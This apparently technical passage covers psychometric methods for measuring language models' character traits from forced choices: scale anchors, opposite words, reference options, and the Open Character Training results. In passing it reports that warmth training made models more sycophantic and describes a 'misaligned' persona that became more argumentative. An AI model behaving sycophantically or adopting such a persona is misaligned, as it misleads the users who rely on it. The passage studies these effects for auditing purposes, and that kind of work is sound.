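Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow (2005), in *An IRT Approach to Constructing and Scoring Pairwise Preference Items Involving Stimuli*, took another route to the same goal. Their Multi-Unidimensional Pairwise Preference model, or MUPP, assumes that a respondent first considers each statement in a pair separately. If the respondent would accept one and reject the other, the choice is obvious. If the respondent would accept both or reject both, he or she reconsiders until only one is acceptable. Let $p_i$ and $p_k$ be the probabilities of accepting each statement on its own. Then

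$$P(i\text{ over }k)=\frac{p_i(1-p_k)}{p_i(1-p_k)+(1-p_i)p_k}$$

Under the model, the cancellation still occurs when a person chooses between two statements. Suppose one person would accept the two statements with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and another with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The first person is more willing to accept both statements, yet both people choose the first statement 80% of the time.

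MUPP adds a separate stage of data collection. Before the test, people respond to each statement on its own, and the analyst uses their answers to estimate how acceptance depends on the trait. The properties of the statements are therefore known before the pairs are scored. Brown points out that nobody had managed to estimate these properties from the choices themselves in tests of several traits. Recovering a respondent's levels still depends on differences between the statements, as in the Thurstonian model, but the analyst no longer has to estimate those differences from the choices.

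MUPP can also handle statements that suit people in the middle of a scale. "My attention to detail is about average" appeals most to someone of average orderliness and less to people at either extreme. In the Thurstonian model, a statement's utility always rises or always falls with the trait. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* uses a version of MUPP with statements of this simpler, Thurstonian kind. That version's choice formula is a logistic curve applied to a weighted difference between two traits, so it is nearly the same as the Thurstonian formula.

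Stark and colleagues include some pairs of statements about the same trait to help fix its origin, and they found in simulations that accurate recovery was possible when about 15% of pairs were of this kind. Brown argues that most designs can recover the origin without them. Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues later used the method in a field setting. Their 15-trait test, described in *Adaptive Testing with Multidimensional Pairwise Preference*, had a computer choose each pair based on earlier answers. Its scores correlated with other measures in the expected pattern.

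### Applying the model to single trait words

The test that Maiya and colleagues gave to language models has one word for each of its 144 traits. A trait with a single item automatically has equal loadings on all its items, so the test falls under the second of Brown's failing cases. No estimator can find the level from these choices, even given the correct average appeal and loading for every word. A program that assumes a distribution of traits will still produce a number, but that number depends on the assumption, because other levels fit the answers equally well.

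An analyst could group the words into broader traits, for example with "warm", "loving", "gentle" and "empathetic" as four items for one trait and "methodical", "systematic", "structured" and "disciplined" as four items for another. If the choice of "loving" depends more strongly on warmth than the choice of "gentle" does, the choices contain some information about levels, as they do in a questionnaire.

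But estimating the loadings requires many respondents. Thousands of trials on one checkpoint give very precise utilities for it, up to a constant, but don't show how the words vary together across models. Maiya and colleagues had three original models and 33 trained versions, whereas the customer service study had 610 people. The 36 models are also far from independent, because each of the 11 personas appears three times and every trained version descends from one of the three originals. Loadings estimated from them would describe how these particular personas differ.

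Also, zero on a scale built this way is the average of the models in the sample, so a warmth score of 1 would mean one standard deviation warmer than that average. Such scores are enough to compare two checkpoints, provided the words have the same thresholds and loadings in both.

### What opposite words can reveal

A pair of true opposites would give the auditor a more direct method. Suppose that "warm" has the utility $u=a+t$ and "cold" has the utility $u'=a'-t$, where $t$ is the model's level of warmth and $a$ and $a'$ are the general appeal of the two words. The contrast between them is

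$$u-u'=(a-a')+2t$$

If the words have the same general appeal in every model, $a-a'$ is a constant that all models share. The contrast then reveals $t$ up to that constant, and the constant disappears when the auditor compares two checkpoints:

$$t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\big[(u-u')_{\text{new}}-(u-u')_{\text{old}}\big]$$

A constant added to all of one checkpoint's utilities also cancels. The method therefore needs no population of respondents, and it assumes loadings of 1 and −1 instead of estimating them.

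Suppose the test in the earlier example, where the model becomes less sarcastic, had also included "cold", with a utility of −2 logits before and after training.

| | Warm | Cold | Candid | Sarcastic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility before training | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility after training | 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Centred score before | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centred score after | 1.75 | −2.25 | 1.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
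| Change in Elo points | +130 | +130 | +130 | −391 | 0 |

If the auditor looked only at "warm", they would again report that the model became warmer. But "warm" and "cold" both gained 130 points, so the contrast between them is still 4 logits and warmth did not change. If the words are true opposites, their shared rise can only come from a fall in the average that the scores are measured from. The auditor can then use this one pair to correct the whole list. Subtracting 130 points from every change shows that candour stayed the same and that sarcasm fell by 521 points, or three logits.

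The result depends on the two words mirroring each other. Suppose training changes the utility of "warm" by $d$ and that of "cold" by $d'$ for reasons unrelated to warmth. The estimated change in warmth is then wrong by $(d-d')/2$. If a model learns to avoid the word "cold" because it sounds like a fault, and the word's utility drops by two logits, the auditor will record one logit of extra warmth. Words may also fail to mirror each other because training can strengthen both tendencies. A model that used one neutral manner for everything might become formal in legal letters and casual in chat, and the utilities of "formal" and "casual" could then both rise.

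Choices between one pair of opposites can't reveal such a failure. A rise of one logit in "formal" with no change in "casual" produces the same choices as a rise of half a logit in "formal" and a fall of half a logit in "casual", if every other word is also half a logit lower in the second case. Several pairs allow a partial check. If they are all true opposites, the midpoint of each pair can move only because the common average moves, so all the midpoints must move by the same number of points. The list also includes "optimistic" and "pessimistic", so their midpoint could be compared with that of "formal" and "casual". If one midpoint rises by 20 points and the other by 150, at least one pair doesn't fit the assumption. Equal movements would support the assumption but not prove it, since training could disturb every pair by the same amount.

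The unit of measurement also remains a problem, because warmth will appear to have changed if the new checkpoint merely chooses more consistently. The Thurstonian model avoids this by assuming that all respondents have the same error variances.

There is a further difficulty when one of the opposites is undesirable. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, describe it in human tests with this block:

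- I have difficulty imagining things.
- I like to talk to strangers.
- I worry about things.

A job applicant who wants to make a good impression will choose the second statement regardless of personality, so the employer can learn about the applicant's traits only from the comparison between the first and third. Jansen and Schulze therefore advise against relying only on mixed keyed blocks where people may fake their answers, even though such blocks give more precise estimates. Psychologists adopted the forced-choice format largely to make people choose between equally attractive statements, and mixed keying tends to undo this.

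A language model trained to be pleasant may treat "cold" the same way. If "cold" loses all of its 347 or so trials, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best-fitting score for it, because a lower score always fits slightly better. The auditor can say the word's win rate is probably below 1%, but can't tell whether warmth has changed between two checkpoints that both reject the word every time.

Running the pair thousands of times would help only if the judge made almost no mistakes. Suppose the old checkpoint picks "warm" over "cold" 99.5% of the time and the new one 99.9%. The contrast has grown by 1.6 logits. If the judge names the wrong word in 1% of trials, the recorded rates are 98.5% and 98.9%, and the contrast appears to have grown by only 0.3 logits.

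The method therefore works best for pairs such as "formal" and "casual", where neither word describes a fault and a model may reasonably choose either. Candour is harder to measure this way. A well-trained model would seldom choose "evasive", which is close to the opposite of "direct". It would choose "diplomatic" more often, but a diplomatic answer can still tell the user the hard truth, so the scores for "diplomatic" and "direct" need not move in opposite directions.

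## The view that levels need an anchor from outside the choices

The method of opposite words assumes that the midpoint between "warm" and "cold" stays where it was, which the choices can't confirm. Those who favour anchors think every comparison of levels needs some assumption or extra measurement of this kind. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, agrees with the critics that comparisons alone can't reveal a scale's origin, but thinks a researcher may still be able to find it. He presents three methods for doing so and applies the approach to value judgments, the kind of data that worried Allport and Vernon.

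Böckenholt's approach compares nested statistical models, where one is a special case of the other. An auditor with anchored data could similarly compare a model that gives the old and new checkpoints the same average trait level with one that lets the averages differ. If the second model fits clearly better, the average has moved relative to the anchor. Without an anchor, the two models fit equally well because the average has no effect on the choices.

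A scale can have a zero and still lack an anchor. In item response theory, the zero is usually the sample average, which ties the scale to a population rather than to the trait, as *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out. *UtilityBench* (2026), which measures how serious a language model's errors are, subtracts the median from its best-worst scores. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) centres each model's utilities on zero separately. These conventions don't affect how options rank within one respondent, but they hide any change that all the traits share, as centred trait scores do.

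Thurstone and Jones noted in 1957 that choices between pairs of options can reveal the origin. Suppose a model can express either "warm" alone or "candid" and "sarcastic" together, and the utilities of the two paired traits add up. If we add a constant $c$ to every utility, the difference becomes

$$(u_{\text{candid}}+c)+(u_{\text{sarcastic}}+c)-(u_{\text{warm}}+c)=u_{\text{candid}}+u_{\text{sarcastic}}-u_{\text{warm}}+c$$

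The constant no longer cancels, because one side has two traits and the other has one. The two models with utilities of (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0) made identical choices between single traits, but the first would pick the pair 88% of the time and the second 27%. However, adding utilities makes more sense for a pen and a book than for two manners of speaking. Sarcasm can make candour sound hostile, so the pair may appeal much less than the sum suggests, and that error would bias the estimated origin.

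### Asking a second question after each choice

Market researchers have the same problem with best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, in which people see four or five items and pick the best and the worst. Jordan Louviere, who invented the method, also asks people after each choice whether all, some, or none of the items are important.

Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, analyses the answers by treating the boundary between important and unimportant as a fifth item whose utility is fixed at zero. If a person says that all four items are important, each of them ranks above the boundary. If the person says that none is, the boundary ranks above all four. If the person says that only some are, the boundary is neither the best nor the worst of the five. Important items therefore get positive scores and unimportant ones get negative scores.

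Orme, who works for the survey software company Sawtooth Software, tested the idea on 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. A first survey ranked all 24. New respondents then saw only the 12 highest-ranked features or only the 12 lowest-ranked, so ordinary scores could not reveal that one list was better than the other. The extra question could. People who saw the better list said that all four items were important 44% of the time, against 16% for the other list. The anchored scores of the two groups, put together, matched the first survey with an $R^2$ of 0.95, or 0.94 among people who had not first described in their own words what mattered to them. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set predicts.)

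The result is impressive, but it concerns group averages. Orme drew both groups in the same way from the same panel, so their average idea of "important" should have been about the same. Two language models are not random samples from one population. Orme also warns that people may have different thresholds for calling something important, and that culture and language may affect those thresholds.

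In an earlier study with the same kind of design, *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff* (2009), Orme compared three other anchors. The items were 30 political issues, and the respondents leaned towards the Democratic Party.

| Anchor | $R^2$ with the first survey |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five issues from 1 to 5 | 0.70 |
| The same ratings, after people also rated the best and worst issues they could think of | 0.83 |
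| Choices between listed issues and people's own best and worst issues | 0.91 |

Random halves of the first survey agreed at 0.96, so the last method came close to the highest agreement that could be expected. The ratings did worse because people adjusted them to the list they had seen. The average rating for a favourite was 3.98 among people who saw the 15 best issues and 3.99 among those who saw the 15 worst. When asked to choose, however, people with the better list preferred their own best issue to their favourite on the list only 25% of the time, compared with 70% for people with the worse list.

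Xiao, Liu and Li (2017), in *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, simulated personality questionnaires that mix forced-choice pairs with statements rated one at a time. They measured reliability as the squared correlation between estimated and true trait levels. In a test of two traits with 20 questions and no mixed keyed pairs, reliability was 0.27 with forced choice alone and 0.62 when four of the questions were ratings. With five traits and 50 questions, ten ratings raised reliability only from 0.63 to 0.70, because the choices already contained more information.

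A few ratings can therefore supply much of the missing information about levels, provided everyone uses the rating scale the same way. The simulated respondents did, but real ones may not. Xiao and colleagues also warn that ratings can bring back the biases forced choice was meant to remove, so they recommend using ratings only for statements that do little to flatter the respondent.

### Asking a model about one trait at a time

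An auditor could add Louviere's question to the trait test. After each choice, or in separate trials, the model would answer whether it would want to express a single trait at all. If $\tau_m$ is the threshold above which model $m$ says yes, then

$$P(\text{yes to trait } i)=F(u_{mi}-\tau_m)$$

The table shows what this adds for the two models that made identical choices.

| Utilities of warm, candid and sarcastic | Threshold | Yes to "warm" | Yes to "candid" | Yes to "sarcastic" |
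|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 92% | 82% | 62% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 38% | 18% | 8% |
| 5, 4, 3 | 5.5 | 38% | 18% | 8% |

With equal thresholds, the two models are easy to tell apart. But the stronger model with a stricter threshold gives exactly the same answers as the weaker one. The question still leaves a free constant, because it replaces an unknown level with an unknown threshold. That helps only if the threshold is more likely than the level to be the same in both models.

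This assumption is risky when comparing two checkpoints of one model. Training that makes a model more agreeable may lower its threshold for saying yes to anything, and the auditor would then record a rise in every trait. A model that accepts every flattering word and rejects every unflattering one also distorts its scores, just as a job applicant who did this would. Measurements of how language models use rating scales can help show how serious these problems are.

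The two kinds of answer can be compared to check whether they measure the same utility. If a model answers yes to "warm" 88% of the time and to "candid" 73% of the time, "warm" is two logits above the threshold and "candid" is one. The model should then pick "warm" over "candid" in 73% of direct choices. If it usually picks "candid", the two kinds of answer do not measure the same utility, and the threshold cannot serve as the origin for the choices.

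*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a similar test to prices. In response to some prompts, a language model gives the maximum amount to pay for an item, which should equal the item's utility compared with buying nothing. In response to others, it gives the price change that would make two offers equally good, which should equal a difference between utilities. The two kinds of answer would agree if the respondent were consistent, but the language models' answers did not.

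### A reference option

Buying nothing is a good reference option because it is the same event for everyone. To create a reference option for character, an auditor could add "your usual manner" to the list of 144 words. In some trials, the model would then choose between a trait and its usual manner. If the utility of that option were set to zero, each trait's score would measure how much the model prefers the trait to its usual manner.

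The extra option wouldn't require much more data. If it appeared about 347 times, like any other word, its score would have a standard error of roughly 19 Elo points, and this error would shift all the anchored scores by the same amount. With 2,000 appearances, the error would fall to about 8 points.

A more serious problem is that character training changes a model's usual manner. Suppose training raises the utility of "warm" from 2 to 4 logits and the utility of the usual manner, which is now warmer, from 1 to 3. "Warm" is one logit above the usual manner both before and after training, so the auditor would report no change. Because the score measures the utility of "warm" relative to the model's usual manner, a very warm model could score zero.

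In practice, the judge also can't recognise a model's usual manner without seeing ordinary replies from the same checkpoint. A fixed description, such as "the neutral manner of an encyclopedia article", would be easier to recognise and would be worded the same for every model. But two models could still differ in how strongly they prefer that manner. A reply always has some manner, so there is no real equivalent of the option to buy nothing. Orme similarly notes that in market research, an item that everyone values equally would be a good reference but is hard to find.

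Researchers have tried to find a natural zero for language models' utilities. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues study which conversations models prefer. As Williams describes the procedure in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a model receives transcripts of two conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in them, and chooses which one made it "more happy / less sad". Ren and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model to the choices and also estimate a zero point, which they interpret as the boundary between good and bad experiences.

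On the Center for AI Safety's website, reflecting on something positive in a user's life scores +2.30 and an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules scores −1.63. Legal and compliance work (+0.13) and nonsensical input (−0.04) are close to zero. Raising the zero point by 0.2 would make legal work count as a bad experience, and lowering it by 0.2 would make nonsensical input count as a good one.

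Ren and colleagues compare models by the share of conversations that are not confidently negative, and find that larger models are less happy than smaller ones in the same family. That comparison is valid only if the zero means the same thing in every model. If the estimated zero were too high for large models, they would look less happy even if they felt the same as small models about every conversation. Ren and colleagues have some evidence for their zero from outside the choices, because models tend to end bad conversations when they can. An auditor of character would need similar evidence that a zero on the trait scale corresponds to something in the model's behaviour.

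### A trait assumed to be unchanged

Instead of adding a new option, the auditor can assume that training did not change one of the existing traits. Any change in that trait's score must then come from the scale, so the auditor subtracts it from the other scores. In the three-trait example, where only sarcasm changed, the result depends on which trait the auditor picks.

| Change in logits | Warm | Candid | Sarcastic |
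|---|---|---|---|
| True level | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Centred score | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Estimate if "candid" is the anchor | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Estimate if "sarcastic" is the anchor | +3 | +3 | 0 |

With "candid" as the anchor, the auditor subtracts 1 from every change and gets the true changes. With "sarcastic" as the anchor, the auditor adds 2, so "warm" and "candid" each seem to rise by three logits, or 521 Elo points. Both sets of changes fit the choices equally well. In general, if the anchor really changed by $\delta$, every estimated change is wrong by $-\delta$.

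An auditor who simply subtracts Elo scores is also using an anchor, the average of all 144 traits, but the median change may be a better one. In the earlier example, training raised 40 traits by two logits each, and the other 104 seemed to fall by 97 points. Because those 104 are the majority, the median change is −97 points. Subtracting it gives them a change of zero and the other 40 their true gain of 347 points. This works as long as more than half of the traits stay the same, but training that reshapes the whole persona could easily change more than half.

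Choosing an anchor because its meaning seems unrelated to the trained trait is not safe either, since training can also change traits that seem unrelated. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models less reliable and more sycophantic. "Factual" would therefore be a poor anchor for such a model, even though it might seem as unrelated to warmth as "historical" does. If the utility of "factual" fell, every other trait would seem to have risen.

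Using several anchors reduces random error. If each score has a standard error of 19 points, a change measured against a single anchor has an error of about 38 points, because it depends on four scores. With the average of ten anchors, the error drops to about 28. But if training moved all ten in the same direction, averaging them would not remove the resulting error. Researchers can use statistical tests to look for anchors that move differently from the rest, but these tests also need a reference to compare the anchors with.

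One anchor fixes the origin but not the unit, because choices alone can't separate larger utilities from more consistent choosing, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves. If the new checkpoint chooses twice as consistently, an auditor who anchors on "candid" will therefore find that sarcasm fell by six logits when it really fell by three. A second anchor can correct this, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale. If traits $A$ and $B$ are both unchanged, the rescaled score

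$$\frac{R_i-R_A}{R_B-R_A}$$

has the same origin and unit in both checkpoints. The two anchors must be well apart. "Warm" and "candid" are both unchanged in the example, but they started at the same level, so the denominator would be zero.

### Comparing two models on one trait

The auditor can also turn the comparison round. Both checkpoints answer the same user message in their ordinary way, with no instruction to pick a trait, and a judge reads the two replies and says which is warmer. If $\ell_{mi}$ is how strongly model $m$ shows trait $i$, then

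$$P(m\text{ beats }n\text{ on trait }i)=F(\ell_{mi}-\ell_{ni})$$

The comparisons are now between models, as on a chatbot leaderboard, and each trait is scored separately. Adding a constant to every model's warmth wouldn't change the results, so they can't show whether a model is warmer than it is candid. But they do rank the models by warmth, which is what the auditor wanted to know. In the three-trait example, a good judge would choose each checkpoint equally often on warmth and candour, and would call the old checkpoint more sarcastic about 95% of the time. The auditor wouldn't have to assume that any trait was unchanged.

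*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that works this way. An AI judge picks which of two replies is, for example, more confident or more verbose. Findeis and colleagues argue that picking the friendlier of two replies can be easier than giving each reply a consistent friendliness score. *MENLO* (2025) found a similar advantage when AI judges graded how native-like replies sounded in 47 languages. The judges were more accurate when they saw two replies to the same prompt together than when they saw one alone.

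The toolkit's measure, called strength, multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the judge picks a winner. Suppose the judge picks a winner on warmth in 80% of pairs and chooses the target model in 70% of those. Agreement beyond chance is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4, so the strength is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same model could score below zero against warmer opponents, so an auditor shouldn't compare strengths from different sets of opponents. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the two checkpoints directly or by fitting a Bradley–Terry model that also estimates every opponent's warmth.

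These comparisons depend on whether the judge can recognise the trait. *ToMATO* (2025) tested this with language models that played characters with assigned personalities. The judge read a definition of a trait and two conversations, and chose which speaker had more of the trait or called it a tie. For four of the Big Five traits, both an AI judge and human judges picked the intended speaker in more than 70% of pairs. They did less well on conscientiousness, which may be hard to see in a short conversation.

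A judge may also let one trait affect its verdict on another. Suppose each logit of lost sarcasm makes a reply seem a third of a logit warmer. Sarcasm fell by three logits in the example, so the new checkpoint would win 73% of the warmth comparisons, as if its warmth had risen by one logit. The centred scores gave the same false result for a different reason. A precise definition of warmth might reduce the judge's error, and human judges could check whether it does.

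### Combining the two designs

Choices among traits leave one free constant for each model, and comparisons among models leave one for each trait. Suppose that both designs measure the same quantity in the same unit, and that we change the levels by amounts $\Delta_{mi}$. Choices among traits stay the same only if a model's traits all shift equally, so that $\Delta_{mi}=a_m$. Comparisons among models stay the same only if all models shift equally on each trait, so that $\Delta_{mi}=b_i$. Neither set of data changes only if

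$$a_m=b_i\quad\text{for every model } m \text{ and every trait } i$$

With two checkpoints and three traits, there are six unknown levels. Forced choices alone leave two free constants, one per checkpoint, and comparisons between the checkpoints alone leave three, one per trait. Together they leave only one, which shifts every trait of both checkpoints by the same amount and so doesn't affect any comparison between them.

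The combined design could save a lot of work. With a thousand comparisons of directness, the auditor could estimate the difference between two similar checkpoints to within about 22 Elo points, at the usual 95% level. Doing the same separately for all 144 traits would take 144,000 judgments, although Findeis and colleagues' toolkit can have a judge assess several traits at once. With the combined design, the auditor could compare the checkpoints on directness alone, use the measured change as the anchor, and calculate the changes in the other 143 traits from the choices.

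Comparing a few more traits would test whether the designs really fit together. Let $J_i$ be the difference between the new and old checkpoints on trait $i$ according to the judge, and let $R$ be the trait's score from the choices. If both designs measure the same levels and the judge uses one unit for all traits, then

$$J_i=\alpha R_{\text{new},i}-\beta R_{\text{old},i}+\gamma$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow for different units in the two checkpoints, and $\gamma$ supplies the missing origin. If the judge compares ten traits, there are ten equations for three unknowns, which leaves seven equations to test the assumption. If the mismatches are large, the auditor should not combine the two designs.

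The trait test and the judge will probably disagree in some cases, because the test requires a model to choose a trait and express it, while the judge assesses what the model does when nobody asks it to choose. A model might pick "direct" whenever it is offered and still give evasive answers in ordinary conversation. Suppose its preference for "direct" rises by one logit, but its ordinary replies are no more direct than before. If the auditor uses the judge's finding of no change as the anchor, every other trait's estimated change will be one logit too low.

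Research on preferences gives mixed evidence for this view. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities fitted to language models' choices and the models' behaviour, whereas Ren and colleagues found that models act to end the kinds of conversation they disprefer. Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate single conversations for happiness from 1 to 7. According to Williams, the average correlation between these ratings and the choices was 0.47 across 42 models, too low to treat the two as the same measurement. Williams adds that the choices might reflect preferences, value judgments or role-play instead of anything like pleasure. Similarly, a model might choose "warm" because it judges that a good assistant should be warm. Even the choices alone may not come from a single set of utilities, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model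 preferences* (2026) found that several rankings of the options predict a model's choices better than one.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model has become more candid with its users should therefore rely on the judge's comparison of ordinary replies, and use the trait choices to fill in other traits only where the two designs agree. To find out whether the model has come to favour candour when it can choose, the auditor cannot use that comparison as the anchor and has to defend an assumption about a reference option, a threshold or an unchanged trait.

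## The view that profiles can be compared without levels

An auditor who asks whether a model puts candour ahead of agreeableness needs no anchor, because both traits belong to the same model and the unknown constant affects them equally. Those who favour comparing profiles, meaning the pattern of each respondent's scores across all the traits, think many useful questions are like this one. A developer may want to know which traits a model favours, whether two models favour the same ones, or whether training changed their order.

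Research on human values provides a good argument for this view. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, explain that researchers who use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values ask people to rate each value, so they could compare levels. But these researchers usually subtract each person's average rating first, which turns the ratings into relative scores. Schwartz defended this partly because people use rating scales differently, and partly because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. When someone who cares about both security and excitement decides whether to take a risky job, the decision depends on which value matters more to them.

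A language model's traits can compete in the same way. When a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem, the model can't both please the user and tell the whole truth. If its candour and agreeableness rose by the same amount, it would make the same choice as before.

### The unit problem

Contrasts are harder to compare between models than within one, because choices leave the scale's unit unknown as well as its origin. Let $u_{mi}$ be the utility of trait $i$ for model $m$ on a scale that all models share, and let $a_m$ stand for how consistently the model chooses. Then

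$$P(i\text{ over }k)=F\big(a_m(u_{mi}-u_{mk})\big)$$

The choices determine only the product of $a_m$ and the contrast. If "warm" is one logit above "candid" and $a_m$ is 1, the model picks "warm" 73% of the time. Doubling the contrast raises this to 88%, and so does doubling $a_m$. The scores that an analyst can compute are therefore

$$s_{mi}=a_m u_{mi}+c_m,\qquad a_m>0$$

where each model has its own unknown multiplier $a_m$ and its own unknown constant $c_m$.

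Market researchers face the same ambiguity. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* warns that a product may get a higher estimate in one group of customers because those customers like it more, or only because they choose more decisively. A company that confuses the two may adopt the wrong marketing strategy.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, so models of different capability probably have different units too.

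### Which comparisons survive

Suppose "warm", "candid" and "sarcastic" have Elo scores of 1200, 1050 and 750 in one checkpoint. The next checkpoint has the same preferences but chooses more consistently, which doubles the gaps between the scores and makes them 1400, 1100 and 500. "Warm" now beats "candid" 85% of the time instead of 70%. "Warm" has gained 200 points and "sarcastic" has lost 250, although the model's preferences have not changed.

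The three traits are in the same order in both checkpoints, and in each the gap between "warm" and "candid" is half the gap between "candid" and "sarcastic". The table extends this to other comparisons.

| Comparison | Survives an unknown constant | Survives an unknown multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rank order of traits within a model | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation between two models' profiles | Yes | Yes |
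| Ratio of two contrasts | Yes | Yes |
| Size of a contrast between two traits | Yes | No |
| Spread of a model's scores | Yes | No |
| Change in a single trait's Elo score | No | No |

Psychologists who study how people change make similar distinctions between a profile's elevation (its average), its scatter (the spread of its scores), and its shape (the pattern that remains). *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* uses three measures of distance between profiles that Cronbach and Gleser proposed. $D^2$ adds up the squared differences between two sets of raw scores. $D'^2$ does the same after subtracting each profile's average, and $D''^2$ after also dividing by each profile's spread. Only $D''^2$ is safe to use with forced-choice scores from two models.

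How much a comparison without levels leaves out depends on the traits. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* followed people through their college years and counted those whose profiles changed by more than chance would explain. On the Big Five traits, about half did when the researchers used raw scores, and subtracting each person's average made almost no difference. When they also removed differences in spread, the share fell to 35%. But when they divided the five traits into ten narrower ones, about half of the students showed notable change with or without these adjustments.

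Some researchers compare only the order of the scores. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a procedure that gives 16 values Elo scores based on a model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then converts the scores to ranks before comparing them with the values the model claims to hold. Neither unknown affects the ranks, but ranking treats a gap of 2 points the same as a gap of 200. On a list of 144 traits, many scores near the middle will be almost equal. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 points, a sampling error of 19 points can move a trait near the middle by about 11 places.

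The table also assumes that inconsistency shrinks every contrast in the same proportion, which isn't always so. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* allows for models that sometimes pick at random, as they may when a dilemma is difficult. If a model does this in a share $\alpha$ of trials, then

$$P(i\text{ over }k)=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)F(u_i-u_k)$$

With $\alpha$ at 20%, contrasts of 1 and 3 logits appear as about 0.8 and 1.8, so their ratio drops from 3 to about 2.4. A judge who names the wrong trait in 10% of trials has the same effect. The order of the traits doesn't change, so rank correlations are safer for this kind of data.

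### Applying the table to *Open Character Training*

Maiya and colleagues compared the rank orders of traits in three models. Among the original models, Qwen 2.5 was more methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 more colloquial, and Gemma 3 more excitable and enthusiastic. The average rank correlation between the models was 0.44 before training with the "loving" persona and 0.87 afterward. Maiya and colleagues interpret this increase as convergence on a similar character.

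Neither unknown can produce this result, so the recorded orders did become more alike. But random error, rather than a change in the models, may account for some of the rise, because error lowers correlations more when scores lie close together, as they did before training. If the true correlation had been 0.87 all along, error would have had to account for about half of the variance in the original scores. With a standard error of 19 points, the standard deviation of those scores would have to be only about 27 points. Error is a more plausible explanation if the scores were updated after each game. With a common chess setting, in which a single game can move a score by up to 32 points, the standard error would be about 53 points and the required standard deviation about 75. Scoring each original model twice would settle how much of the rise is due to error, because the correlation between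 the two runs shows how much error there is.

A high correlation may also reflect a pattern that nearly all assistants share. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, found the same problem in data on couples' emotions. Most people report more happiness than anger, so almost any two people seem similar. In preliminary work, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was high for every couple at every moment.

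The same mistake is easy to make with trait words. Suppose two models agree on which 72 of the 144 words are desirable and rank all of those above the other 72, but order the words within each half at random. The difference between the halves accounts for three quarters of the variance in the ranks, so the two rankings would correlate at 0.75. To reach 0.87, they would need a correlation of only about 0.48 within each half. Much of the convergence could therefore be a shared preference for desirable words.

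Personality researchers handle this by separating the normative part of a profile, which resembles the average person's, from the distinctive part. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) compared 4,115 people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by someone who knew them well. Before correlating the profiles, the researchers measured each trait relative to the average for a comparable group. An auditor could similarly subtract each trait's average score across all 11 personas and correlate what is left. The auditor could also check how strongly "loving" Llama correlates with "flourishing" Llama. If that correlation is also near 0.87, the convergence is not specific to the "loving" persona.

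*Multiple latent orderings* finds that even when two models' average profiles truly agree, the several rankings behind their choices can differ. A user who gets a single reply from each model may therefore find their manners quite different.

The wider spread of scores after training is harder to interpret. Maiya and colleagues call the trained assistant more "opinionated" because the standard deviation of its scores rose sharply. Because the unit of the scores is unknown, we can safely conclude only that the recorded choices became more one-sided. An auditor who only wants to predict those choices may not need to know why.

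A change in the judge's error rate is a more serious concern, because it could widen the spread without any change in the model's choices. Suppose a model picks "gentle" over "formal" 90% of the time both before and after training. If training makes the model's manner easier to recognise, so that the judge's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the recorded win rate for "gentle" rises from 74% to 86%. The gap between the two traits grows from about 182 Elo points to about 315. An auditor could check for this by assigning one of the two traits to the model and measuring how often the judge names it correctly, before and after training.

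The instruction to choose at random provides another check. A model that follows it should pick each trait about equally often, so its scores should differ only by sampling error. If they differ by much more, either the model isn't choosing at random or the judge is responding to the model's general manner.

Maiya and colleagues also list the five traits that gained the most Elo points and the five that lost the most. These changes depend on both unknowns. In the example with three traits, "warm" had the largest gain and "sarcastic" the largest loss only because the checkpoint became more consistent. Greater consistency raises every score that was above average and lowers every score that was below it. Most assistants already prefer "supportive" to "arrogant", so greater consistency alone could produce part of the lists for "loving" and "flourishing".

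The auditor can separate the two effects by plotting the new scores against the old ones. A change of unit would leave all the traits on a straight upward line, apart from random error. Traits far from the line changed relative to the others, and a change of unit can't explain why two traits changed order. For the "misaligned" persona, Maiya and colleagues found roughly the opposite changes: the model became more argumentative and less remorseful. A model that merely chose less consistently could also produce opposite gains and losses, but it couldn't reverse the order of any two traits.

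### Separate scales for separate personas

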